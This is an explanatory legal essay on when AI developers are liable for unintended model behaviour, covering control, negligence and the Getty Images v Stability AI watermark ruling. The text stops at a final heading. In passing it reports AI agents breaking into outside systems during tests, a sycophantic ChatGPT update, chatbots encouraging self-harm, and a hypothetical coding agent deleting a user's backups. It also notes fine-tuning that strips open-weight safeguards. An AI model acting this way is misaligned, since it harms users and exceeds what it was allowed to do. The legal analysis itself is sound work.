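# Control as the basis for holding AI developers responsible for unintended model behaviour

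## What is unintended model behaviour, and what does a developer control?

Unintended model behaviour is any output or action of an artificial intelligence (AI) model that its developer did not aim for, even if the developer expected it. Image generators have put other companies' watermarks on new pictures. Chatbots have accused real people of invented crimes and encouraged users to harm themselves, and AI agents (models that carry out multi-step tasks on a computer with little supervision) have broken into outside systems during tests. Someone harmed by such behaviour cannot sue the model, because AI systems have no legal personality, as the Law Commission of England and Wales notes in *AI and the Law* (2025). The claim must be against a person or a company, and the obvious candidate is often the developer, the company that trained the model. Courts and legislators then tend to ask what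 the developer could have foreseen and prevented, which depends on how the model came to behave as it did.

### From data to behaviour

In older, rule-based AI, engineers wrote the rules, and the same input gave the same output. A modern model learns from examples instead. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio and colleagues) describes a network of simple processing units joined by connections, each with a strength, or weight. The weights start out random. Engineers choose a large body of data and a training objective, which for many language models is predicting the next piece of a text. An algorithm, rather than an engineer, then repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the network meets the objective better. In *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025), a dispute over an image generator, the High Court in London described much of the model's functionality as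 "indirectly controlled via the training data".

A second round of training, called post-training, turns this raw predictor into a product. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, describes its version in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The model first trains on sample answers written by people or existing models. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes responses to a prompt, a set of scoring rules (reward signals) rates them, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make higher-rated responses more likely. The developer chooses the reward signals and how much each one counts, but the model may learn something from them that the developer did not intend.

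In one harmless example, the word "goblin" appeared in ChatGPT's answers 175% more often after OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to a "Nerdy" personality that users could select, which accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". OpenAI had meant the personality's reward signal to encourage playfulness, but in 76.2% of the datasets it audited, the signal gave higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins. The habit then spread to conversations where users had not selected the personality, probably in part because OpenAI had reused some of the model's own answers as training data. OpenAI dropped the reward signal and filtered the training data. GPT-5.5 was already in training by then, so for its coding tool OpenAI relied on a written instruction not to mention the creatures.

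OpenAI chose the reward but did not choose the goblins. Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, compares this position to that of someone who makes a fair die, choosing the spread of possible results but not the number that comes up on a given throw. On this view, a language model is a die with an enormous number of sides, and its developer has shaped the odds. The Law Commission regards modern AI systems as less predictable and less controllable than other software. Kim (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Should Not Become a “Black Hole” for Human Agency*, objects that words such as "autonomous" and "unpredictable" play down people's ability to take and use control. The die analogy helps explain how both can be right. OpenAI could not have predicted which answer would contain the next goblin, but it could count goblins across millions of answers, find the cause and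 reduce the number.

### Where a developer can act

A developer first chooses what goes into the training data. Filtering that data has an advantage over every later measure, because nobody can reactivate a capability that the model never acquired. But researchers do not yet know which material produces which capability, and a model trained on filtered data can still use dangerous information that a user or a search tool supplies. The developer then chooses the training objective, the reward signals and any fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of examples.

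The developer can evaluate the model before release. OpenAI runs standard test sets, has experienced staff talk to the model, checks its answers on high-stakes subjects and gives it to a small number of users for comparison with the old version. Evaluations give the developer knowledge of the model's behaviour, and perhaps a reason to delay release, but they don't suppress any behaviour by themselves.

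If the model runs on the developer's own servers, the developer still has control over it. It can add guardrails, which filter or check the model's inputs and outputs, and put standing instructions (a system prompt) before every conversation. Stability AI, for instance, blocked the prompts that Getty Images said had produced infringing pictures, and Getty dropped that part of its case because it had largely got what it wanted. The developer can also set terms for who may use the model and for what. Monitoring can reveal faults that no test looked for. OpenAI, for example, has AI models read past conversations, where users' settings allow it, for signs that a person grew more upset during the conversation. The developer can also update the model for everyone or withdraw it.

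A developer loses much of this control with an open-weight model, one whose weights anybody can download, run and alter. The comparison below draws mainly on *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI.

| Point of action | While the developer hosts the model | Once others have downloaded the weights |
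|---|---|---|
| Data selection | Leaves out material that would teach the behaviour | Lasts best, and resists later tampering more than other measures do |
| Training and fine-tuning | Rewards wanted responses and trains the model to refuse others | Stays in the weights, but others can undo it |
| Evaluation | Can delay or change a release | Comes too late for the copies already out, though it can inform warnings |
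| Guardrails | Screen every prompt and response | Anyone can switch them off; they still help careful users |
| Access terms | Developer can refuse or suspend users | A licence remains, but altered copies do not reliably carry its restrictions |
| Monitoring | Covers use on the developer's servers | No central view, only indirect signs such as publicly hosted variants |
| Updates | Reach everyone at once | Reach only those who choose to install them |
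| Withdrawal | Possible at any time | Impossible for existing copies |

Other people can undo a developer's safety work with little effort. Tse and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples defeated leading methods for making a model forget dangerous knowledge. Ordinary customisation can also weaken safety training, even when nobody intends harm. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper and colleagues, 2026) reports that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable safeguards.

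A developer that publishes a model's weights has full control only until release, and some developers plan their releases accordingly. Z.AI first gave its GLM-5.3 model to vetted security partners, then widened hosted access, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. What a developer could have done therefore depends on the date. A company that could have filtered its training data in January may be unable to stop a copy running on someone else's machine in June.

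### Intending, knowing, foreseeing, preventing

Discussions of responsibility often conflate four questions: whether a developer intended an output, knew of it, could have foreseen it, and could have prevented it.

A developer intends an output when it aims to produce it, so unintended behaviour is by definition behaviour the developer did not aim for, even if the design choices behind it were deliberate.

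Knowledge here means being aware that the model does a particular thing, not just that models make mistakes. The Law Commission imagines a company whose AI system writes to investors without human review and learns that false statements sell. The company knows that the system is making statements but does not know that any are false. In some settings, courts also treat a person as knowing what reasonable inquiry would have revealed, which lawyers call constructive knowledge. *Operational Agency* (2026) similarly argues that a developer cannot plead ignorance of risks identified in its own system's logs.

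Foreseeability depends on what a reasonable person in the staff's position would have expected, rather than what the staff actually knew. The result depends largely on how broadly one describes the harm. The Law Commission gives the example of a household robot that injures an infant while cleaning, for reasons nobody can explain, after an enormous number of tests without a single injury. English negligence law does not require the exact mechanism to be foreseeable, and it is foreseeable that a machine moving around the same rooms as a child might hurt the child somehow. Taken far enough, this reasoning makes almost every AI accident foreseeable. *Acting with AI* (2026) accepts that failures of this kind are foreseeable as a class, but objects that such a general finding helps only to establish that some duty of care exists, and cannot be used to divide the fault among several parties.

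Finally, control is the power to make a behaviour happen, stop it or make it rarer, whether or not anyone uses that power. Control comes in degrees, and controllability measures how far the developer could have reduced a given behaviour at the relevant time, what resources that would have taken and what side effects it would have had.

Three invented cases pull these ideas apart.

A health chatbot sometimes gives the adult dose of a painkiller when a parent asks about a child. Testers have reported the fault. A filter that checks each dose against a published table would catch nearly every error and take a week to build, but the company launches without it. The company does not intend any wrong doses, but it knows about the fault, can foresee the injury and has an easy way to prevent it.

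A translation model drops the word "not" from about one long legal sentence in fifty thousand. The developer has measured this and has tried new data, new reward signals and a second model to check the first. Each attempt either fails to lower the error rate or makes translations of ordinary sentences worse, so the developer publishes the rate and releases the model. It knows as much about its fault as the chatbot company does about the wrong doses, and the harm is just as foreseeable, but it has no good fix. It could still make the model refuse legal texts, or keep the whole model off the market. Since a developer can nearly always decline to release a model, it is nearly always true that it "could have prevented" the harm, but we learn little from this unless we also know what the developer would have had to give up.

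Suppose a coding agent, told to free up disk space, deletes the user's backups. The developer didn't know it would do this because nobody had tested the agent on a full disk. But the developer still had control, since it could have run that test in an afternoon and prevented the deletion by instructing the agent to ask before deleting backups. Few people would have foreseen the loss of these particular backups, but almost anyone would expect an agent with permission to delete files to sometimes delete the wrong ones.

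OpenAI's situation in April 2025 resembled the coding agent case, though the fit is less clear. An update to its GPT-4o model made ChatGPT sycophantic. It flattered users, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but no pre-release evaluation measured it. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but the standard tests and the user trial looked good, and the company released the update. It finished the rollout on a Friday, saw the problem by Sunday and changed the system prompt that night. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about a day. OpenAI had control throughout, but its prior knowledge is harder to classify because it was aware of the general risk and had only a hunch about this model.

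### What the law asks of a defendant

The legal categories that apply to such events differ in how much they depend on a defendant's state of mind and how much on its conduct. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) defines a tort as an act or omission that causes legally recognised harm to people or property. Some torts, such as battery, require intention, others require only carelessness, and some require neither.

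A defendant is liable in negligence if it owed a duty of care and caused harm by taking less care than a reasonable person would have. The claimant need not prove that the defendant intended the harm or knew it would happen, but the defendant is typically liable only for harm it could reasonably have foreseen.

Under strict liability, a defendant who did something the rule covers is liable regardless of its state of mind or how much care it took. Strict liability is the exception in English law. CMS's *UKJT consultation*, a law firm's summary of a draft legal statement on AI harms, explains that without negligence or a promise of a particular result, those who suffer losses usually bear them.

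Product liability is the best-known strict liability rule. A commercial seller is liable if its product was defective when sold and the defect caused the injury, and the claimant does not have to prove carelessness. But in disputes over a product's design, many US courts require the claimant to show a reasonable alternative design, meaning a safer version that was practicable at an acceptable cost. Liability in these cases therefore depends partly on what the maker could have done.

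Trademark infringement is, broadly, the unauthorised use in trade of a sign identical or similar to a registered mark, in a way the statute forbids. In the UK and the European Union, the claimant does not have to prove intention or knowledge, but the defendant must itself have used the sign commercially. This requirement made Stability AI's control over its model relevant in the watermark case.

Control is not the whole test in any of these categories, but the appeal of making it so is easy to see. The Law Commission notes that one purpose of European product liability law was to place responsibility on those in the supply chain with the greatest ability to reduce harm and to insure against it. Hilbert reaches a similar position by starting from intention, tracing each output to deliberate design choices and grading responsibility by what each party knew or should have known. A rule based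 on control would require less, since anyone who could have suppressed a behaviour would be responsible for it. The makers of the health chatbot and the coding agent would both be liable, even though the coding agent's maker did not know about the problem. The maker of the translation model would be liable only if keeping a useful product off the market counts as suppressing its faults. If a deployer, a business that builds the model into its own service, could have added the missing filter just as easily, both the deployer and the developer would be liable.

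## Why was Stability AI held responsible for watermarks it did not want?

Getty Images sells licences for photographs. Every picture on its websites carries a grey translucent banner bearing the name Getty Images or iStock, its sister brand, and only paying customers get a copy without it. Stable Diffusion, Stability AI's image generator, was trained on billions of pictures from collections that others had gathered from the web, one of which contained about 12.3 million Getty items. When users asked the model for a Japanese temple garden, or for two girls hugging, it sometimes produced a new picture with a slightly garbled Getty banner across it.

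On 4 November 2025 the High Court held that Stability, not its users, had put the watermarks on the pictures, and that in a few cases this infringed Getty's trademarks. Nobody had wanted the watermarks, which made the pictures useless to the people who had asked for them and which Stability's staff treated as a fault to fix. Getty had to prove that Stability had "used" the marks, but not that it had done so carelessly or intentionally. Both sides argued about use largely in terms of control.

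### Whose use is it?

Under the Trade Marks Act 1994, using a sign includes fixing it to goods and offering goods or services under it. The Act does not specify whose use it is when a technology company and its customer each play a part. On this question, English courts follow decisions of the Court of Justice of the European Union, because this part of the Act grew out of EU law. The High Court drew two requirements from those decisions. The defendant must engage in "active behaviour" and have "direct or indirect control of the act constituting the use", and it must use the sign in its own commercial communications. A company that only sets up the technical means for someone else to use a sign does not itself use the sign, even if it charges for the service.

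Stability relied on a line of European cases in which the defendants had escaped liability on this ground. In *Google France*, advertisers paid Google to show their advertisements to people who searched for particular words, some of which were other companies' trademarks. Google stored the words and displayed the advertisements, but the court held that only the advertisers were using the marks. It reasoned the same way in *L'Oréal v eBay*, finding that the sellers, not eBay, used the marks in their listings.

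In *Daimler*, a garage that was no longer an authorised Mercedes-Benz dealer tried to remove online advertisements that still described it as one, but some stayed up. The court held that the garage was not responsible for an advertising provider that ignored its express instructions, or for other websites that acted on their own initiative. In *Coty*, Amazon stored and dispatched perfume for an outside seller without knowing that the bottles infringed a trademark. Storing goods counts as use of the trademark only if the company storing them aims to sell them, and only the seller had that aim.

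*Coty* also explained that control matters because only someone with direct or indirect control over the use can effectively stop it. A trademark owner usually wants a court order ending the use, and such an order is useless against someone who cannot obey it.

### Who controlled the watermarks?

Stability argued that it fell within this line of cases because its users wrote the prompts and it had merely given them a tool. The High Court accepted all four of Getty's points in reply: Stability had trained the model, it could have removed watermarked pictures from the training data, it had made the model available to the public, and the finished picture, watermark included, was its own communication to the customer because its model had generated it. Unlike in *Daimler*, where advertising websites stood between the garage and the advertisements, no independent business stood between Stability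 and the watermark.

The first two points depend on how a watermark gets into a model. The expert witnesses, Professor Farid for Getty and Professor Brox for Stability, agreed that Stable Diffusion produced Getty watermarks because its training pictures contained them. A network may memorise a whole picture if it is trained on that picture too many times, but to memorise only the watermark, it probably has to be trained on many different pictures that carry it, with different captions. Getty's barrister suggested to Brox that Stability had presumably failed to remove such pictures, and he answered that this was his guess. From version 2.0 onwards, Stability had chosen the dataset's contents and any filters. Version 1 had a more complicated history, but Stability had taken responsibility for it by offering it on its own platforms.

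Customers could use the model in three ways. They could pay to use DreamStudio, a website that needed no technical skill, or the Developer Platform, which let programmers send requests to Stability's servers. Stability screened prompts and finished pictures on both, blocked content it did not want to return, and altered some prompts that named celebrities. More technical users could also download the model and run it themselves. Stability had less control over this use, but it had still produced the weights and written the code that people downloaded from version 2 onwards.

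The remaining issue was how much control users had. Stability's barrister first submitted that the user was completely in control, but accepted under questioning from the judge that this was an overstatement. Farid agreed that a more detailed prompt gives the user more control, but only up to a point. If nobody had trained the model on pictures of dogs, he said, it would never produce a dog however often he asked. He contrasted Photoshop, where the artist places every pixel, with an image generator, where at some point the user presses a button and loses control over the result. The High Court accepted this evidence.

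Stability argued that no customer would want a watermark, since it spoils the picture. The judge held that this counted against Stability, because someone who neither wants a watermark nor asks for one can hardly be said to control when it appears. Stability was therefore the only party with any meaningful control over the watermarks. Its terms of use made customers wholly responsible for what they generated, but the judge held that the terms did not change who in fact had control, even if a customer remembered them in full. Stability also suggested, in a footnote, that generating a picture was the customer's private act and so fell outside trade. This argument failed for the same reason, because it depended on the customer having total control.

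Control was not enough, because Getty also had to show that customers would read the watermark as a message about where the picture came from. Stability called the watermarks artefacts of the technology and pointed out that they were often misspelt and sat above an illegible photographer's name. The High Court found that many technically skilled users would understand why the marks appeared, but that a significant proportion might still think Getty had licensed its photographs for training. Some DreamStudio users might think that Getty had supplied the picture itself. There was little direct evidence of such confusion. The best was an October 2022 message in which an American user asked Getty whether pictures with an iStock watermark were legal to use and how Stable Diffusion licensed material from the company.

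### When the user asks for the output

Stability argued by analogy with outputs that users ask for. Earlier in the litigation, Getty's own barrister had told the Court of Appeal that when someone prompts the model for images of child sexual abuse, that person commits the crime, not Stability. Users likewise choose to make other pornography, violent pictures and propaganda. Stability asked why the user, rather than Stability, should not also be responsible when a harmless prompt happens to produce a watermark.

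The High Court answered that a watermark may appear even when the user has not sought one. Customers may feel more responsible for an output if they deliberately tried to produce it. The judge applied this reasoning to a customer who tries to copy a Getty photograph without paying for it. If the copy has a watermark, that customer can only think that the attempt to copy caused it, and will not take it as a message from Stability.

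Stability also tried to have more uses treated as deliberate. It argued that anyone who added "news photo" to a prompt was going beyond the model's intended scope, because the documentation for Stable Diffusion warned that its makers had not designed it to depict real people or events accurately. The judge replied that use outside the intended scope is not misuse. Many customers would not know about the limit, and those who did would still attribute an unexpected watermark to the model's training.

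The judge contrasted watermarks with pornography when discussing what customers would think, but the contrast also shows that Stability's technical power does little to determine whether it is responsible. Stability could filter both out of its training data, and it could also screen generated images for pornography on its own servers. It had at least as much power over pornography as over watermarks, yet the judge was far more willing to attribute the pornography to the user.

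### How little Getty proved

Nobody knows how often the watermarks appeared. In July 2022, before the first release, a Stability employee reported seeing one in perhaps every 20 to 25 architectural pictures. In March 2023 another employee compared two development versions of a later model, SD XL, and found a watermark in every second picture from one version and in none from the other. Both reports were impressions based on particular kinds of prompt. At trial, Getty relied on experiments with prompts its lawyers had chosen to provoke watermarks. Stability ran 1,000 prompts written by real users through four versions of the model, making 4,000 requests to each, and got no watermarks. The experts agreed that Getty's method probably overstated the general rate and Stability's probably understated it.

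Stability held better evidence of how often watermarks appeared, in the form of more than 243 million pictures that DreamStudio users had made. Its solicitors warned that transferring the pictures would take 472 hours and that storing them would be extremely expensive. Getty decided not to ask for them. It did not need to prove how often watermarks appeared, because Stability had never pleaded that the number was too small to matter. For each version of the model and each mark, Getty therefore had to show only that at least one user in the UK had probably received a watermark.

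Even this low threshold ruled out much of Getty's evidence. Many of the experimental prompts were long captions copied from Getty's website, and the High Court found no evidence that real Stable Diffusion users copied captions in this way. In a sample of 10,000 genuine prompts, only one, "a flower in the middle of the desert", matched five or more words of a Getty caption. However, the judge accepted that people use the phrases "vector art" and "news photo" in prompts, and these phrases had produced watermarks in early versions of Stable Diffusion.

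| Version of Stable Diffusion | iStock watermark | Getty Images watermark |
|---|---|---|
| v1.x, through Stability's own platforms | Infringed, as both identical and likely to confuse | Appeared, but Getty offered no suitable example for comparison |
| v2.x | No evidence that it appeared in real use | Infringed in v2.1, as similar and likely to confuse |
| SD XL and v1.6 | No evidence that it appeared in real use | No evidence that it appeared in real use |

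The first row leaves out copies of v1.x that CompVis, an academic group, had released on its own pages. The second row reflects a one-letter difference. In the clearest real example, the temple garden, the banner appeared to read "imaiges", so the judge held that it was not identical to Getty's mark but was similar enough to confuse people. All the findings of infringement depend on a handful of example pictures. The model generates each watermark anew, and some are little more than a smudge, so a finding about one does not automatically apply to others. CMS's *Getty Images v Stability AI* stresses that the judge avoided generalising beyond the proven instances. Taylor Wessing (2025) expects evidence about the probability of an infringing output to matter in future cases, if anyone can calculate that probability.

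In its main experiments, Getty tried 2,600 times to get a watermark from SD XL and v1.6 and failed every time. Separate tests produced one from SD XL and three from v1.6, but with the kinds of prompt that the judge had already dismissed as unrealistic. Getty's staff and lawyers had searched social media and found no complaints about either model after release, which was striking because people had made an estimated 12.59 billion pictures with all variants of Stable Diffusion by August 2023. The High Court inferred that filtering of the training data had by then become good enough to prevent watermarks in ordinary use.

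Getty also brought a claim under section 10(3) of the Act, which protects well-known marks from free-riding and from damage to their distinctiveness or reputation, but lost it completely. The law requires a change in consumers' economic behaviour, or a serious likelihood of one. Getty had pleaded that people would use Stable Diffusion to get Getty-style pictures without paying, but the judge pointed out that they would only end up with another watermarked picture. Getty's experiments had produced watermarked pictures of the singer Miley Cyrus partly undressed, but Getty had no evidence that a real user had ever generated one.

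Stability was not free-riding either. It gained nothing from watermarks that made customers throw pictures away, and the judge found no basis for inferring that it had intended them. She noted that it had tried to filter them out from version 2 onwards, with some success. Stability's good intentions and efforts helped it on this claim, but had not helped it on the question of use.

### Does control over the data amount to control over the output?

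The European rule requires control of the act that constitutes the use, which here was putting a mark on a picture. Stability's control came earlier, over the training data from which the model learned to draw the mark. The High Court found this sufficient because the rule allows for indirect control and the outputs are at least indirectly a product of the training data.

On its own, this argument would also make Google, eBay and Amazon users of the trademarks in their cases, because each had some power to prevent the infringement. Google built its advertising system and could have refused to sell trademarks as search terms. eBay could have taken down listings, and Amazon could have declined to ship the perfume. Yet the European court held that none of them had used the marks. The reason given in *Coty* does not solve this problem. It makes control a necessary condition for using a sign,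 which does not show that everyone who can stop the use is a user.

The earlier cases are better distinguished by who chose the sign. In those cases, advertisers had picked the search terms or sellers had listed the goods, whereas Stability's system drew the watermarks itself, without a customer supplying them. On this reading, the judgment is sound but narrower than it first appears. It supports holding a developer responsible for a mark that its model adds unasked, but offers much less guidance on cases where a user types "with a Getty watermark". Getty had excluded from the case any prompts containing its own marks.

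Stability described the watermarks as artefacts, which came close to arguing that they were an accident and that nobody had used the sign because nobody had chosen it. The judge answered that customers would see a commercial message whether or not anyone meant to send one. This is consistent with a law that protects buyers from confusion, but it makes the result depend on how customers interpret a particular picture as well as on who had control.

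The case only partly shows whether Stability would still have been responsible if it had done everything possible to filter the data and failed. Version 1.2 had used a filter that removed pictures with more than an even chance of containing a watermark, and Stability had also tried to filter the data for version 2. Watermarks got through, and Stability was still liable for version 2.1. Brox told the court that even now nobody can build a filter that is always right. Excluding Getty's own websites would not have been enough either, because people copy Getty pictures to Pinterest, as a Stability employee remarked.

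Stability would probably still lose even if it used the best possible filter and only one watermark got through in every ten million pictures. Getty could no longer argue that filtering might have prevented that watermark, but its other three points would stand, and the user would still have no say in whether the watermark appeared. Stability also could not use the garage's defence from *Daimler*. The garage escaped liability because another business had defied or ignored its wishes, whereas an imperfect filter is part of the developer's own process. In this area of law, control determines who is responsible for the mark, and the court does not ask whether that party tried hard enough to prevent it.

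Once someone has downloaded version 2.1 to a private computer, Stability cannot stop that copy from producing watermarks, and a court order against Stability would not change that. If control is required because it lets the defendant end the use, Stability should have had a stronger defence for downloaded copies. The High Court recognised that Stability had less control over them but made no exception. It must therefore have regarded control at the time of training and release as sufficient. That seems fair to Getty, since otherwise a developer could escape responsibility by giving its model away, but it does not fit well with the reason given in *Coty*.

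### The appeal and the wider picture

No higher court is about to settle these points. Mondaq's *Getty granted permission to appeal secondary copyright infringement findings* reports that the judge let Getty appeal on copyright but refused Stability permission to appeal on trademarks. Popple and Acton (2026) describe the trademark findings as limited and historic. Getty's appeal is about whether the model is an "infringing copy" of its photographs, a claim that failed because Stable Diffusion does not store or reproduce them. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* places the Court of Appeal hearing in 2026. The outcome may change Stability's position on copyright, but it will not decide who used the watermarks. On that question, the High Court's 2025 judgment is persuasive but not binding for other High Court judges.

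American news publishers have made a similar complaint about text. In *Advance Local Media v Cohere*, filed in New York in February 2025, a group of publishers alleged, among other things, that the AI developer Cohere's model invented articles and presented them under the publishers' names. They brought this part of the case under the Lanham Act, the federal trademark statute, which forbids commercial uses of a mark that are likely to confuse people about where something comes from. In November 2025 the court refused to dismiss the trademark claims. At that stage a US judge assumes that the alleged facts are true, so the court found the claims arguable without deciding whether Cohere had infringed.

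Invented articles are an intermediate case between the watermarks and the pornography. A user who asks for a story from a named newspaper wants the newspaper's name to appear, but on a genuine story. The user can't control whether the model makes one up, while the developer can at least try to train it to return nothing when it has no such article. The reasoning about unwanted watermarks would therefore support holding the developer responsible here too, even though the user typed the name.

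European copyright law may go further. Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion* reports that an Advocate General, an adviser to the EU's highest court, has suggested that Google could be liable when responses from its Gemini chatbot infringe copyright in news articles. The opinion does not bind the court. The legal test also differs, because copyright liability depends on who copied a work or communicated it to the public, not on whether readers were confused about its origin. But someone who asks a chatbot what an article says may well want the article's own words. If the court follows its adviser, a developer could be liable in copyright for output the user wanted, and could not defend itself simply by pointing to the user's request.

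## When is failing to prevent unintended behaviour negligent?

Stability AI's attempts to filter watermarks out of its training data did not change the finding that it had used Getty's marks. In a negligence claim, the quality of those attempts would be a central issue. The claimant must show that the developer breached a duty of care and that the breach caused the harm. The harm must also fall within the scope of liability, so it cannot be too remote from the breach or too much the result of someone else's actions. Control matters at each of these stages, but a developer that could have prevented the harm is not automatically liable.

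### Does the developer owe a duty?

Under American law, anyone whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm must ordinarily take reasonable care to avoid it. The duty not to cause purely financial or emotional harm is much narrower, and *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) argues that this leaves a "remedial black-hole" for AI. Suppose a developer carelessly releases an AI sales agent that defrauds a customer. A human agent would have committed fraud, but a model cannot commit a tort, and the developer owed the customer no duty to prevent a purely financial loss, so nobody is liable. The result is the same if a chatbot has highly sexual conversations with a child who suffers severe distress but no physical injury. Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, wants courts to fill the gap with a duty to take care not to release models that do things that would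 be crimes or intentional torts if a person did them.

English law is more reluctant to impose duties on developers. *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* (July 2026) sets out how existing law would apply to harm that nobody caused deliberately. Lavy, Munden and colleagues wrote this legal statement for the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel of legal experts backed by the Ministry of Justice. The statement does not bind any court, but lawyers quoted in Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* expect it to be influential because there have been few cases.

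Under the statement, a developer is more likely to owe a duty if its product has a narrow purpose. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* gives the example of a tool that helps radiologists read scans. Its developer may owe patients a duty if it knew, or should have known, that the tool was likely to make harmful errors that radiologists would struggle to notice. The maker of a general-purpose model is unlikely to owe a duty for "unforeseeable or insufficiently tested uses", because the model has so many possible uses that it may be hard to show that the maker should have foreseen a particular one. Presumably, a business that adopts the model for a new purpose, rather than its maker, should test it for that purpose.

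This reasoning protects a developer whose model is used somewhere unexpected, such as in the controls of a chemical plant, but it offers much less protection for uses the developer itself promotes. A company that sells a chatbot to the public for everyday conversation can hardly call a conversation with a distressed teenager unforeseeable, even if the model can do many other things.

A developer might also owe a duty because it created a "source of danger" that someone else misused. The statement calls this "not impossible" where a developer releases a model without suitable safeguards, knowing that it could cause certain kinds of harm if misused. But it says such cases are likely to be rare, and the more general the model's purpose, the more extreme the circumstances would have to be. It compares the developer to a knife manufacturer, who knows that some customers will stab people but is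 not generally responsible when they do.

A&O Shearman doubts the comparison, because misuse of an AI model could do far more serious and widespread damage. It also cites *Begum v Maran* (2021), in which a shipbroker had sold a ship for scrap, knowing that it would probably end up in Bangladesh, where shipbreaking yards had dangerous working practices. The Court of Appeal found only that the broker arguably owed a duty of care because it had created a source of danger, and English courts remain very reluctant to recognise duties to an indefinite class of people. Still, the case is a closer match than the knife for a developer that publishes a model's weights, because the broker could choose whether to make the sale but had no power over how the yard treated its workers.

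Knife manufacturers also cannot see what their customers are doing, whereas a developer that hosts its own model can refuse a request or suspend an account. The statement allows for this difference. It says a developer is unlikely to be liable for misuse unless the AI was obviously dangerous or the developer could have stopped the misuse and did not act "when it should have done". Hausfeld's *Old Law, New Tech* reads the statement as making responsibility depend on control rather than mere involvement. This is partly right, but the words "when it should have done" mean the claimant must also show that a reasonable developer would have used that control.

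### The precaution not taken

To prove a breach, the claimant normally names a precaution that the developer could have taken but did not. In *Raine v OpenAI*, filed in California in August 2025, that precaution is more time for testing. The family of a teenager who killed himself after talking to ChatGPT alleges that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety evaluation into a week so that it could launch GPT-4o a day before a Google product. OpenAI answers that it tested the model thoroughly and took reasonable steps.

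The best-known way to decide whether a precaution was worth taking comes from *United States v Carroll Towing* (1947). A barge broke loose in New York Harbor, hit a tanker and sank with its cargo of flour. The man in charge of it had been ashore for 21 hours, and had he been aboard he could have called for help in time to save it. Judge Learned Hand wrote that the owner's duty depended on three things: the probability that the barge would break away (P), the size of the loss if it did (L), and the burden of adequate precautions (B). Failing to take a precaution is negligent if

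B < P × L.

The harbour was crowded and tugs were constantly moving barges, so the court thought it fair to require someone on board during daylight working hours.

For a precaution that reduces a risk without removing it, P × L has to be the expected harm that the precaution would avert, not all the harm that the product causes. Suppose a filter on a medical chatbot would avert $8 million of expected harm a year and cost $3 million to run, but would also block some harmless questions. If these refusals cost users $4 million a year, the total burden is $7 million, which is less than $8 million, so leaving the filter out is negligent. If the refusals cost users $6 million, the burden is $9 million and leaving the filter out is not negligent. The developer has the same power to prevent the injuries in both cases, and the same number of people get hurt without the filter.

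Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer deciding how freely its model should answer questions about safe and unsafe doses of a common medicine. Developers now have substantial but imperfect control over such answers, through fine-tuning and written principles that help to generate training data. A developer that had to pay whenever someone used its model's answer to harm themselves might make the model refuse far too often. Under a negligence rule, the developer pays only if its decision to let the model answer was unjustified, at least if courts get the facts right.

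Courts may find it hard to weigh refused answers fairly, because the injured person is in the courtroom but the thousands of people who would have received a useless refusal are not. Few of them would ever know what they had missed. Jurors also may not see the formula, since the standard California instruction asks them only to decide how "a reasonably careful person" would have acted in the defendant's situation. The formula is therefore more useful for organising the evidence than for predicting a verdict.

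Sometimes nobody can name a precaution that would have worked, as with the translation model that occasionally drops the word "not". Gabriel Weil, a law professor who favours strict liability for advanced AI, argues that negligence law cannot address such cases because it covers safety measures and not the decision to carry on a dangerous activity at all. Ramakrishnan replies that releasing the model can itself be the breach. In *Bolton v Stone* (1951), a case about a cricket ball hit out of a ground, Lord Reid said that people should not play cricket on a ground if they cannot do so without creating a substantial risk. In *Lance v Wyeth* (2014), Pennsylvania's Supreme Court accepted that a drug company breaches its duty by marketing a drug it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use.

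Ramakrishnan seems right about the principle. The formula can account for it by treating the value people would have got from a product as the burden of withholding it. For the translation model, that value probably exceeds the harm from one error in every fifty thousand long legal sentences. A chatbot that sometimes encourages suicide might be harder to defend, especially if the developer could have kept it from children without withdrawing it from everyone. But American courts sometimes dismiss claims that making a product was negligent in itself, leaving that judgment to legislators or social norms. Ramakrishnan expects few courts to dismiss such a claim about a model that urges a child to kill himself.

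### What if no developer takes the precaution?

According to an essay in Noema, developers are liable for negligence only if they skip "well-established" precautions that the claimant can prove would have prevented the injury. On this view, a company that does the usual fine-tuning and testing is probably not liable if someone bypasses its model's guardrails to run a huge scam, even if its engineers knew the guardrails were unlikely to hold.

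In law, following usual practice does not rule out negligence. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their coal barges in a gale off the American east coast. The tugs had no working radios and so missed the weather warnings. Few tug companies then supplied radios, but Judge Hand, who later wrote the *Carroll Towing* opinion, held the owners responsible. He reasoned that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a cheap new device, and that courts have to decide what care requires.

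Custom still carries a lot of weight as evidence. If most developers try to break their own guardrails before release and one does not, that company will struggle to explain why. Following custom also helps a defendant, though not conclusively. But a handful of companies set the custom in frontier AI, and their practices change quickly. If all of them skipped the same test to save time, that would be little evidence of whether the test was worth doing. *The T.J. Hooper* also helps claimants only if they can point to a precaution that, like the radio in that case, already existed and was affordable, so it does not help them if preventing the behaviour would have required solving an open research problem.

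Following industry custom would protect developers more if courts treated them as professionals, as some American scholars have proposed. In English law, the test for professionals is whether a reasonable body of the profession would have acted as the defendant did. A standard modelled on medicine would therefore give developers more say in what counts as reasonable care, although it may sound demanding.

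### Can a jury judge machine learning?

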